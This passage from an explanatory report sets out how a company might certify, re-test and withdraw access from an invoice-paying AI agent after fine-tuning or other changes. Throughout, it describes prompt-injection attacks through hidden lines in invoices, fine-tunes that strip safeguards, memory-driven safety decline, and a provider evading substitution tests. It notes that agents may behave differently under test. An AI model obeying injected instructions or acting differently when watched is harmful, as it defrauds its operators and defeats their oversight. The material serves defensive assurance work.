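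The rule should cover compressed copies too. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues which suggest that heavy compression makes a model less safe than milder compression does. A compressed copy has had no further training, but its weights and hash differ from the original's.

One objection to re-testing after every update is the cost, since developers may fine-tune a model every week and many of the changes turn out to be small. *SafeGene* addresses the same burden by aiming to avoid a full repeat of safety training after each update. But these studies give developers no reliable way to know beforehand which changes will be small. A short test that covers the relevant permissions may be affordable even when a full evaluation isn't.

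The rule could also lead people to discard useful information. If the original model obeyed half of all hidden instructions, a company would be foolish to assume that training it on invoices had fixed the problem. The original model's results are a reasonable first guess about the new model, particularly about its weaknesses, and can help testers decide what to test first. They are misleading when someone presents them as measurements of the new model.

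Hosted models are harder to check because the customer can't access the weights to calculate a hash. The invoice company would have to rely on the provider to give each version a fixed name and never change the weights behind it. If the provider reserves the right to update a model under the same name, the company can't tell which release its test results apply to.

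## Certifying agents, and what other licensing systems do

The invoice company could buy an agent that somebody else has tested instead of testing one itself. The seller might show it a *certificate*, a statement by an assessor that a particular version of an agent met stated requirements. Unlike a credential, no payment system accepts a certificate as proof of who is calling. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, similarly separates the question of which agent is acting, and for whom, from the question of whether that agent will stay within its limits.

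### Proposed certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to a given model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. The developer would give an outside assessor a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The assessor would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back. Feng and colleagues suggest that the assessor could be a government body such as UK AISI, a non-profit such as METR or a private company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

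A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, giving the agent a tool that edits a database creates new situations where it should ask for approval. The developer would then have to apply again, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. A faster review would be risky for fine-tuning, whose effects are hard to predict. The certificate would also leave out much of what the invoice company needs to know. An agent that always asks a clerk before paying could earn a low autonomy level even if it repeatedly submits forged invoices for approval.

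*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that could state which tools an agent can use, how capable it is, how closely people supervise it or how it handles sensitive data. A user, the company running the agent or an outside auditor could make these claims. Chan and colleagues want certificates to contain only what somebody can feasibly find out. An auditor can check a list of tools, but may have no useful way to show that an agent will never break a safety rule.

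Anyone relying on such a certificate has to check that its claims are true and that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with. Chan and colleagues leave open how to do the second check and when to revoke a certificate. They point out that claims about future behaviour may go out of date as an agent keeps running. Certification is difficult partly because they want to certify an *instance*, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory, and the memory changes with every task.

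Certificates could also determine which outside systems an agent may enter. Suppose the invoice agent logs in to a supplier's website with the company's account to download a statement. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether the website's owner should be able to refuse it just because it is software. In their economic model, letting websites refuse any agent discourages people from investing in useful agents, while letting users send any agent leaves the website and third parties carrying some of the risk. They favour protecting a certified agent's access if its user has authorised it, can revoke that authority and can audit what it does, and letting the website refuse any other agent. Their simulations are illustrative and don't measure a real dispute. The proposal would also make a wrongly issued certificate more harmful, since the website would lose its right to refuse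 the agent.

### The certificates that companies can buy now

Autonomy certificates are still a proposal, but a commercial scheme called AIUC-1 already operates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, gives the steps:

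1. The developer and assessors decide which agent to assess.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the developer's policies and safeguards, and helps to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and other realistic threats, and checks for leaked data, invented answers and unsafe tool calls.
4. An audit compares the evidence with the standard.

Sigman, who works for the accounting firm Schellman, puts the usual duration at four to eight weeks. Schellman became the scheme's first authorised auditor in February. Schellman (2026) says it collects and reports on evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced its accreditation in November. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

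BlackLine, an accounting software company, claims to be the first "agentic financial operations platform" to hold the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A month earlier, AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Buyers can look for certified firms in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). According to the Alliance, certificate holders undergo attack tests every quarter and a review of their controls every year.

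Quarterly tests are more frequent than most audits, but a company can fine-tune a model between them. If the invoice agent passed a test on 1 July and the company fine-tuned it on 10 July, the new model would handle about 5,500 invoices before the next test on 1 October.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises a more basic problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The developer chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the assessment covers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of each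 loss AIUC bears and how many of the outsiders harmed by agents make a claim.

TRUSTe, an older scheme, certified the privacy practices of websites but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make, as Chan and colleagues recount. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with the certificate were significantly *less* trustworthy than those without it. A certificate that is easy to get is most valuable to a firm that customers have reason to doubt. The company buying an agent should therefore follow Zeltser's advice and ask BlackLine, or any other seller, for the latest quarterly results and the exact agent, tools and model versions they cover, though TRUSTe's failures don't show that AIUC's tests are poor.

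Singapore has started by certifying the firms that test AI systems. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains that businesses had no clear way to identify a competent testing firm. One founder complained that many testers run generic jailbreak prompts, whatever the system does or connects to. The government-backed programme opened on 14 October and accredited five firms for a year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Each accreditation covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. Accreditation makes a testing firm more credible, but customers still have to judge the agent themselves.

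An assessor can also examine the controls around the model. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a gateway that checks an agent's permissions and blocks forbidden actions. The security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 and found none unmet, though one area remained in doubt. These findings would still apply if the invoice agent's model were fine-tuned, but not if the gateway's own software changed.

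### How four older systems deal with change

Hospitals, governments and safety regulators have spent decades deciding whom or what to trust with dangerous work. The comparison below uses US rules.

| System | What it permits | On what evidence | What needs new approval | How anyone watches fitness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital privileges | Named procedures at one hospital | Licence, training and record of past cases | A procedure that isn't on the doctor's list | Reviews of cases and periodic reappraisal |
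| Security clearance | Eligibility to see secrets up to a stated level | A background investigation | A higher level | Automated record checks and a duty to report certain events |
| Aircraft type certificate | One design, which manufacturers can then build | Engineering data, ground tests and flight tests | Every change to the design, with more evidence for major ones | Defect reports and compulsory repairs |
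| Predetermined change control plan | Listed changes to a medical device without a new application | A description of the changes, a test protocol and an assessment of the risks | Significant changes outside the plan | Records of each change and reports of injuries and malfunctions |

Federal rules require a hospital's surgical department to keep a roster of each practitioner's privileges, meaning the procedures they may perform, based on their competence. A surgeon approved to remove an appendix needs separate approval to operate on a heart. Hospitals commonly have a colleague observe the first few cases under a new privilege. Hospitals must consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when a doctor applies and every two years after that. If a hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence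 or conduct, it must report the restriction to the data bank, so other hospitals can see it when they check. An equivalent for agents would record which versions companies had withdrawn, and why.

Under Executive Order 13526, people with a security clearance must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a *need to know* the particular information before they can read it. Similarly, the invoice company's access tier makes the agent eligible to pay suppliers, and each task then allows one payment. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. Under *continuous vetting*, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records can raise an alert at any time, and clearance holders must report events such as foreign travel and arrests.

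The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from each individual aircraft. A type certificate covers the design, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which it can get only if it matches that design and is safe to fly. Under the FAA's rules, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and an extensive enough one requires a new type certificate. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to deal with it.

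The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem as the invoice company when manufacturers wanted to keep retraining the AI in their medical devices. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and a change that fails its tests shouldn't go into the product.

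### Where the comparison with a licensed person fails

Hospital privileges and clearances are granted on the assumption that a person will stay much the same after being examined. People change, but a surgeon's judgement rarely changes overnight without anyone noticing. By contrast, an engineer can replace an agent's weights in minutes and leave its name, account and clean record in place.

A licence also works partly because its holder can lose it. Surgeons have careers to protect, and patients can sue them. If withdrawing an agent's certificate hurts anyone, it hurts the developer. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents aren't legal entities, and propose *identity binding*, which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. That person or company is more like an aircraft manufacturer than a pilot.

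The largest difference from licensing people is that many companies can run copies of the same agent. Suppose 100 companies each employ a clerk, and a forged invoice has an independent 1% chance of fooling each one. A thief who sends it to all 100 would get one payment on average, and rarely more than four. Now suppose the companies instead run identical copies of one agent, which all respond in the same way, and the forgery has a 1% chance of fooling that version. The thief would still get one payment on average, but would now have a 1% chance of getting 100 payments at once, worth up to €50,000 if each payment is capped at €500.

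A certificate for a widely used agent therefore carries more risk than a certificate for one clerk, and ten customers' success with the agent doesn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. But one repair can reach every copy, much as an airworthiness directive can require the same fix on every affected aircraft.

Some features of personal licensing still carry over. The company should grant permission for particular actions, as a hospital does, and supervise the agent's first cases at each new tier. It should decide whether an agent is eligible for access separately from whether its current task requires it, and continuous vetting is a better model than an annual review. But an agent has no debts or arrests to check, so the evidence has to come from its logs and repeated tests.

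### What aircraft and device rules add

Aircraft and device rules fit better because they approve a version of a product and treat modification as normal. They also give the manufacturer continuing duties. For an agent, the equivalent of a type certificate would cover one combination of weights, harness, instructions and tools. The equivalent of an airworthiness certificate would show that the copy running in, for example, a company's accounts department matches that combination.

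The FAA's division of changes into minor and major is harder to apply to AI agents. An engineer can usually calculate how a heavier seat will affect an aircraft's balance, but no one can calculate how fine-tuning will affect an agent's behavior, so any classification made before testing is partly a guess.

Even in aviation, a product can change beyond what its original approval covered. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX under an amended version of a type certificate from 1967. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing increased the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the increase. Two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346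 people. Assessors of AI agents likewise need to be told about changes to what the software may do, even if the developer considers them adjustments to an approved product.

The FDA's approach avoids some of the guesswork, because test results after each change decide whether the new version goes into use. The invoice company could write a similar plan for its monthly fine-tuning:

```
Allowed change:    train the same model on more past invoices
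Must stay fixed:   harness, instructions, tools, permissions
Tests before use:  500 invoices kept out of training,
                   at least 98% matched correctly
                   600 hostile invoices,
                   no forbidden tool calls
If a test fails:   keep using the old version, record the failure
Outside the plan:  a different base model, a new tool,
                   a higher payment limit
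```

The plan should also limit retries. A model that obeys 0.5% of hostile invoices has about a 5% chance of passing the 600-invoice test by luck. If the company trained 20 such models with different random seeds and tested each one, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. The company should therefore record every attempt and test a repaired model on new hostile invoices.

A device plan also depends on a fairly narrow intended use, such as finding a certain abnormality in a scan. The invoice agent has a narrow use, but a general office assistant doesn't, and it would be hard to write a test protocol for everything it might do. Medical devices also seldom face attackers who adapt to each update, but agents may, so a plan for agents needs new attacks as well as new data.

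Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a commercial assessment from BSI, the British standards body. It tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, not just the underlying model. The scheme covers chatbots and similar software and measures qualities such as correctness and toxicity, so an agent that handles invoices would also need tests of its tool calls.

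### Tying the certificate to the running agent

A certificate is useful only if the company can tell that its agent is the one the assessor tested. The simplest way to link the two is for the certificate to include a version identifier, which the harness uses to request that version from the provider. This shows only which version the company asked for, so the contract should require the provider to keep the weights behind that identifier unchanged.

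A signed record is stronger. The assessor calculates a hash of each file it tested, including the weights, harness code, instructions and tool descriptions, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the assessor and that nobody has altered it. If the company holds the weights, its authorisation server could stop issuing the agent access tokens once the files' hashes no longer match the list.

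The signature proves that certain files passed, but a computer could hold those files on its disk while it runs others. The harness could report the hashes of the files it is using, but somebody who has tampered with it can make it report the hashes of the certified files instead. The list also omits the agent's memory, because it changes as the agent works. The company could clear the memory before each invoice so that the agent always starts from the tested state.

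*Hardware attestation* addresses the first gap. Some processors can run software in a protected area and record hashes of what they load there. The processor signs this record with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The company sends a new random number with each request, and the processor includes it in the signed reply, so nobody can reuse an old reply. If the hashes match the certificate, the company has good evidence that a particular machine loaded the certified files.

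Attestation can work for a hosted model without revealing its weights. The assessor publishes the hash of the version it tested, the provider's hardware produces a signed report with the hash of the version it loaded, and the customer compares the two. The customer also needs proof that its requests go to that machine, because the provider could show a report from one computer and answer from another. The provider can supply this proof by including the machine's encryption key in the signed report. An assessor that tests through the provider's ordinary interface has the same problem, because it must trust the provider about which weights produced the answers.

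Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so a faithful copy of an unsafe agent would pass. The tool servers may run elsewhere and change independently of the agent. Customers also have to trust the chip's design, and researchers with physical access have extracted the signing keys from some processors.

Many providers' customers will have none of this and can only compare answers. To test for a substituted model, the company records the certified version's replies to a fixed set of prompts and later sends the same prompts again. Suppose a substitute gives a recognisably different reply to a fraction $q$ of the prompts. The chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is

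$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each prompt the substitute answers has a 2% chance of revealing it ($q = 2\%$), a test of 200 prompts misses the substitute about 2% of the time. If the provider sends only one request in 20 to the substitute, each prompt has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and the test misses it 82% of the time. A fine-tuned model that behaves differently only when a prompt contains one unusual phrase could be just as hard to detect.

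Detecting a change is harder in practice than in this calculation, because a hosted model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The company has to send each prompt repeatedly, measure how much the replies normally vary, and look for a shift larger than that. A clear shift shows that something has changed, although the cause might be the provider's settings rather than the model's weights. Finding no shift doesn't prove that the model is the same. The provider might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the certified version, so the company should mix them with ordinary invoices and change some of them regularly.

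These tests cost little and don't need the provider's cooperation, so the company should run them alongside a fixed version name. They would probably detect a careless replacement of the whole model but could miss a small update. If the provider doesn't offer attestation, the company should set its payment limit assuming that the certified model might change without notice.

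## Deciding when to test again and when to withdraw access

Expiry dates don't ensure a new test after changes such as the fine-tuning on 10 July, so the invoice company also needs *re-evaluation triggers*, which are events that require new testing before access continues. It should write these down in advance, because otherwise the person who wants a change will often be the one who decides whether it needs a test.

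### The triggers

In the table, "full tests" means 500 ordinary invoices and 600 hostile ones. Tier 0 is the sealed copy, tier 2 lets the agent draft payments for a clerk to release, and tier 3 lets it pay sums under €500.

| What changes | How the company notices | Access in the meantime | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their hash no longer matches the tested version | The old version keeps its tier; the new one starts at tier 0 | Full tests |
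| Prompt | The harness rejects any prompt without an approved version number | As for weights | Full tests |
| Tools | A daily comparison of the tool list with the inventory | The old tools only | A check for outward channels; hostile invoices aimed at the new tool |
| Memory | The harness counts new entries | The same tier, with the memory emptied | Hostile invoices, with the memory full and then empty |
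| Harness | The hash of its code changes | As for weights | Full tests; attempts to exceed each limit |
| Provider's model | A notice from the provider, or different answers to fixed prompts | The old version if the provider still offers it, otherwise tier 0 | Full tests |
| Data or surroundings | A monthly count of languages, layouts and new suppliers | The same tier for familiar invoices; clerks handle the rest | Ordinary and hostile invoices of the new kind |
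| A safeguard fails | Daily attempts at payments that the system should refuse | Nothing that relied on the safeguard | The safeguard, then whatever relied on it |
| An incident | A report from a clerk, a supplier or the bank, or an alarm | Tier 0 until someone finds the cause | A reconstruction with variations, then full tests |
| A new kind of attack | Security notices and other companies' reports | Tier 3 if the payment rule would stop it, otherwise tier 2 | The attack, with variations |
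| Time | The expiry date | None after that date | Full tests with new attacks |

When the company plans a change to an agent, it can keep the old version running while it tests the new one, but after an unannounced change it has to cut the agent's access before testing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An automatic rule is much safer than an email to a manager, because the agent could pay dozens of invoices before the manager reads the email.

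The right test depends on which part of the bound $p \times L$ has changed. New weights or a new attack can raise $p$, the chance of a harmful action, so the company needs to test the agent with more hostile invoices. A failed payment limit raises $L$, the largest possible loss, so the company has to test the limit by attempting forbidden payments. Raising an agent's payment limit also makes it more dangerous, even if its behaviour stays the same. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which writes technical standards for government bodies, advises monitoring changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations as well as its behaviour.

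### Changes that leave the weights alone

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that a model's safety can change when developers build a scientific agent around it, even though the weights stay the same. It recommends testing the complete agent, and testing again whenever the model, instructions, tools or coordinating code change. The experiments didn't separate the effects of these parts, so a company can't use the results to justify skipping a re-test when one of them changes.

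Prompt edits are the easiest changes to overlook. Suppose a clerk, tired of correcting old order numbers, adds a line to the agent's instructions: "If the supplier says an order has been replaced, use the new number." The edit takes a minute and works well on honest invoices, but it also instructs the agent to obey the hidden line that swapped the printer paper for the disputed toner.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a method for testing and repairing a single prompt edit, then accepting or rejecting it, while the weights and code stay fixed. If the edited agent fails a test, the method uses rollback probes to investigate the changed instructions and uses the failures to guide the repair. The experiments used edits prepared in advance, so they provide little evidence about the quality of edits that staff might write in a hurry.

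An agent with a memory can change without anyone editing it. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experiences from harmless tasks and used them in later ones. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

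*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a different pattern in one experiment, where the agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. A company that tested its agent only in the first week would catch the early decline but miss this collapse. The table therefore bases the timing of memory tests on the number of new entries. The invoice agent has little need to remember one invoice while handling the next, so the company can avoid most of this problem by clearing the agent's memory after each invoice.

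A clean test doesn't prove that a memory is safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that an unsafe update can lie dormant until a later task activates it. For example, a stored note that a stationery supplier has changed banks does nothing until that supplier's next invoice arrives. Testers should read the stored entries as well as watch the agent, and start new sessions in which the agent has to retrieve those entries.

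Sometimes the agent stays the same but its environment changes. For example, if the company buys a German firm, the agent may start to receive 300 invoices a month in German. If every hostile invoice in the tests was in English, the results are poor evidence of how the agent handles an instruction hidden in a German one.

### Tying permissions to current evidence

An approval can outlast the reasons for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, which still relies on its stored approvals. The attacker uses those approvals to reach customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

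Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's permissions as the evidence for them changes:

1. The owner sets a ceiling $A$, the most the agent may do. No test result can raise it.
2. The system selects the evidence that is both *valid* and *applicable*. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and in date, and applicable if the conditions it assumes still hold. If $E_t$ is all the evidence at time $t$, and $X_t$ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings, the system keeps

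$$E^*_t = \{e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \text{ and } \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)\}.$$

3. This evidence supports a set of claims $C_t$, such as "the current model matches invoices reliably".
4. The owner's policy $P$ converts the claims into current permissions, which can never exceed the ceiling:

$$A^{\text{eff}}_t = F(A, X_t, E^*_t, C_t, P) \preceq A.$$

5. Whenever the permissions change, the system raises a version number by one. Every approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it, and the system refuses the action if that number is out of date.

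In Shajari's trading example, an agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which changes the version to 42 even though nobody has edited the policy or the agent. Shajari's system then refuses the order, and the agent has to seek approval again under version 42. A system that treated the queued order as already approved would send it to the broker.

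After the fine-tuning on 10 July, the invoice company's 600 clean trials are still valid evidence, because they happened and nobody has tampered with the record. However, they were run on the old weights, so they don't apply to the new ones.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place orders of up to $10,000 without supervision. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the evidence, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The prototype restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to the covered conditions. With the same evidence but a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live, with a limit of $5,000. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard correctly left the permissions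 unchanged.

These results are fairly weak evidence that the system would work in a company. Shajari is the sole author, designed both the prototype and the tests, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. The 48 scenario tests of the trading version show that the software follows its design in one domain. They include no comparison with a good conventional system, such as short-lived tokens with hand-written rules for cancelling them. The test of outdated orders used versions 1 and 2 and sent the order directly to the program that guards the broker rather than through a queue.

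The method also depends on someone listing what each piece of evidence assumes, and on the system detecting when an assumption fails. If nobody reports the fine-tuning, the version number stays the same and the old permissions continue. Shajari acknowledges that an agent may behave differently in tests, so valid and applicable evidence could still mislead. An attacker might also fake warning signs to make the system revoke a useful agent's permissions.

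The invoice company can use the main idea without the software by recording what each test result depends on:

| Evidence for tier 3 | What it depends on | Does it apply after 10 July? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses payments outside the limits | Payment software | Yes |
| No tool can send data out | Tools and network | Yes |
| The clerks' catch rate on planted errors | The clerks and the kind of error | Partly, since the new model may make subtler mistakes |
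| 98% correct on 500 ordinary invoices | Weights, prompt, harness | No |
| No successes on 600 hostile invoices | Weights, prompt, harness, choice of attacks | No |

### Legal thresholds

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, takes on a provider's duties under EU law only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the fraction stands in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

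The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by that provider counts as part of the same model's life, however extensive. An outside company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

The invoice company will come nowhere near it. When a developer trains all of a model's weights, the compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens processed. Suppose the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, and the company trains the same weights three times on 24,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens each. Its share of the original compute is about

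$$\frac{3 \times 24{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.00001.$$

The fine-tuning would have to be about 35,000 times larger to reach the one-third threshold. But Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with only 340 examples, and adding a new prompt or tool uses no training compute. A threshold low enough to cover a 340-example fine-tune would cover almost every fine-tune, so lowering it wouldn't solve the problem. The rule is reasonable for deciding who has to document a model, but treating "less than a third" as permission to skip a test would be a bad mistake.

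The AI Act's separate concept of *substantial modification* comes closer to what the company needs. It covers a change made after an AI system's release or first use that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alter its intended purpose. Because the definition depends on the change's effects, even a small fine-tune can qualify. In *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy points out that a company that makes such a change may take on a provider's duties. The exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

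A company may not know what a change has affected until it tests the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk anyway, because the Act's list of uses concerns matters such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

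### Developers' own triggers

Developers of large models have set their own triggers for re-testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one built around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

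The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. That condition is close to Shajari's idea of applicability, and more useful to the invoice company than a fixed amount of compute. But both frameworks were written for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so an agent could become much worse at resisting a forged invoice without crossing any of their thresholds.

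### Nine successes in 600

The company runs its 600 hostile invoices through the fine-tuned version in the sealed copy. Nine succeed, though none had worked on the old version.

If the fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the nine successes would have been equally likely to occur in either test. The chance of all nine occurring in the second is about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%.$$

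The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's measured rate is $9/600 = 1.5\%$, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.8%.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, so they mean little if the nine invoices are copies of one attack. The comparison also needs the same hostile invoices in both tests, because a new set might be harder. The company could check this by running the old version on the new set.

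The new version failed to meet the pass mark of zero that the company set before the test. With the €500 cap, the expected loss is at most €1,800 a year, and a manager might reasonably tolerate that and leave the new version in charge of payments. But that figure excludes losses from a thief who keeps reusing a wording that works. If the company can accept losing €1,800 a year, it should set a looser pass mark for the next test and still count this result as a failure.

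### How large a repeat test has to be

An engineer retrains the model and proposes a quick check on 60 hostile invoices. All 60 fail to fool it. If the true rate were still 1.5%, the chance of this clean result would be

$$0.985^{60} \approx 0.40.$$

A model that nobody had improved would pass about 40% of the time. With 200 trials the chance falls to $0.985^{200}$, or about 5%. The next table gives the chance that a test finds nothing at three rates.

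| True success rate | 60 trials | 200 trials | 600 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 40% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A short test is still worth running first. If any of the 60 attacks works, the company can skip the other 540. If none works, it should continue to 600, because the old version was allowed to make payments on the basis of a test with no successful attacks, which put an upper bound of 0.5% on the attack success rate. Running 200 attacks with no successes would make a rate of 1.5% unlikely, but a test of that size has a considerable chance of missing a rate of 0.5%.

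### Choosing the tier

The new version should stay at tier 0. Even read-only access requires a test with no forbidden tool calls, and this version has made nine. The old version can keep paying small invoices until 31 July, since the evidence for it still applies. The company loses only the better handling of suppliers' layouts that it wanted from the fine-tuning.

The choice is harder if the old version is gone, perhaps because the provider has retired it. A manager may want to put the new version at tier 2, where a clerk releases each payment. On the autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, the clerk would go from observer back to approver. The clerk would stop a payment for an absurd amount, but the hidden line about the toner produces a draft with a real supplier, a real order and a plausible sum, which a busy clerk could easily approve. The clerks should therefore process the invoices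 themselves until the new version passes.

### Withdrawing access

Now suppose an engineer had switched the new version on as soon as the fine-tuning finished, on Saturday 10 July, and nobody ran the hostile invoices until the following week. The result arrives at 10:00 on Wednesday 14 July, by which time the agent has handled about 190 invoices. The company would need to act in this order:

1. The finance manager disables the agent's identity, which blocks new tokens and those already issued.
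2. The payment system raises its permission version from 7 to 8. The payments that the agent queued on Tuesday evening carry the number 7, so the system holds them. A clerk reviews them and pays the genuine ones, because the suppliers are still owed their money.
3. The clerk looks for wrong payments that have already left the company and asks the bank to recall them. Shajari separates creating a payment, releasing it, the bank's acceptance and the entry in the accounts. After the bank has accepted a payment, a new version number can't stop it.
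4. The IT department searches for other routes in, such as refresh tokens, API keys, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that access can linger after an agency fails to shut an agent down properly.
5. The engineer restores the old weights and removes anything the new version wrote to memory. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, memories, search indexes and files can preserve an update's influence after its source has gone.
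6. The finance manager gives the restored version a new credential at tier 3, once its hash matches the tested one.

None of these steps depends on the model obeying an instruction to stop. The clerks should also check all 190 invoices. If 1% were hostile and 1.5% of those succeeded, there is only about a 3% chance that any attack worked, but at two minutes per invoice the check takes just over six hours.

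### The route back

The testers start with the nine invoices. Suppose most of them contain a line saying that one order has replaced another. The company's past invoices include genuine notes like this, which clerks followed after phoning the purchasing team. The training data contained the note and the clerk's final match, but not the phone call, so the model learned to follow such notes without a check. The engineer can remove those examples, or change their answer to "send to a clerk", and retrain the model from the old version.

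The retrained model then has to earn its access:

1. It handles the nine invoices and several variations of each. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding every failure to a permanent set of regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't returned.
2. It takes the full tests, with attacks that the engineer hasn't seen. The pass mark is again no successes in 600.
3. It processes real invoices alongside the old version for two weeks without any right to write. The clerks examine every invoice on which the two disagree.
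4. It drafts payments for a month.
5. It pays one small invoice in ten, then all of them. The harness returns to the old version automatically if the new one makes a forbidden tool call.

This takes about two months, while the original move from tier 0 to tier 3 took six. The company can move faster this time because the evidence about the payment limits and outward channels still applies, and because last year's invoices can replace some of the waiting. The old version will also need a new test if it is to keep paying invoices after 31 July.

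### When re-testing costs too much

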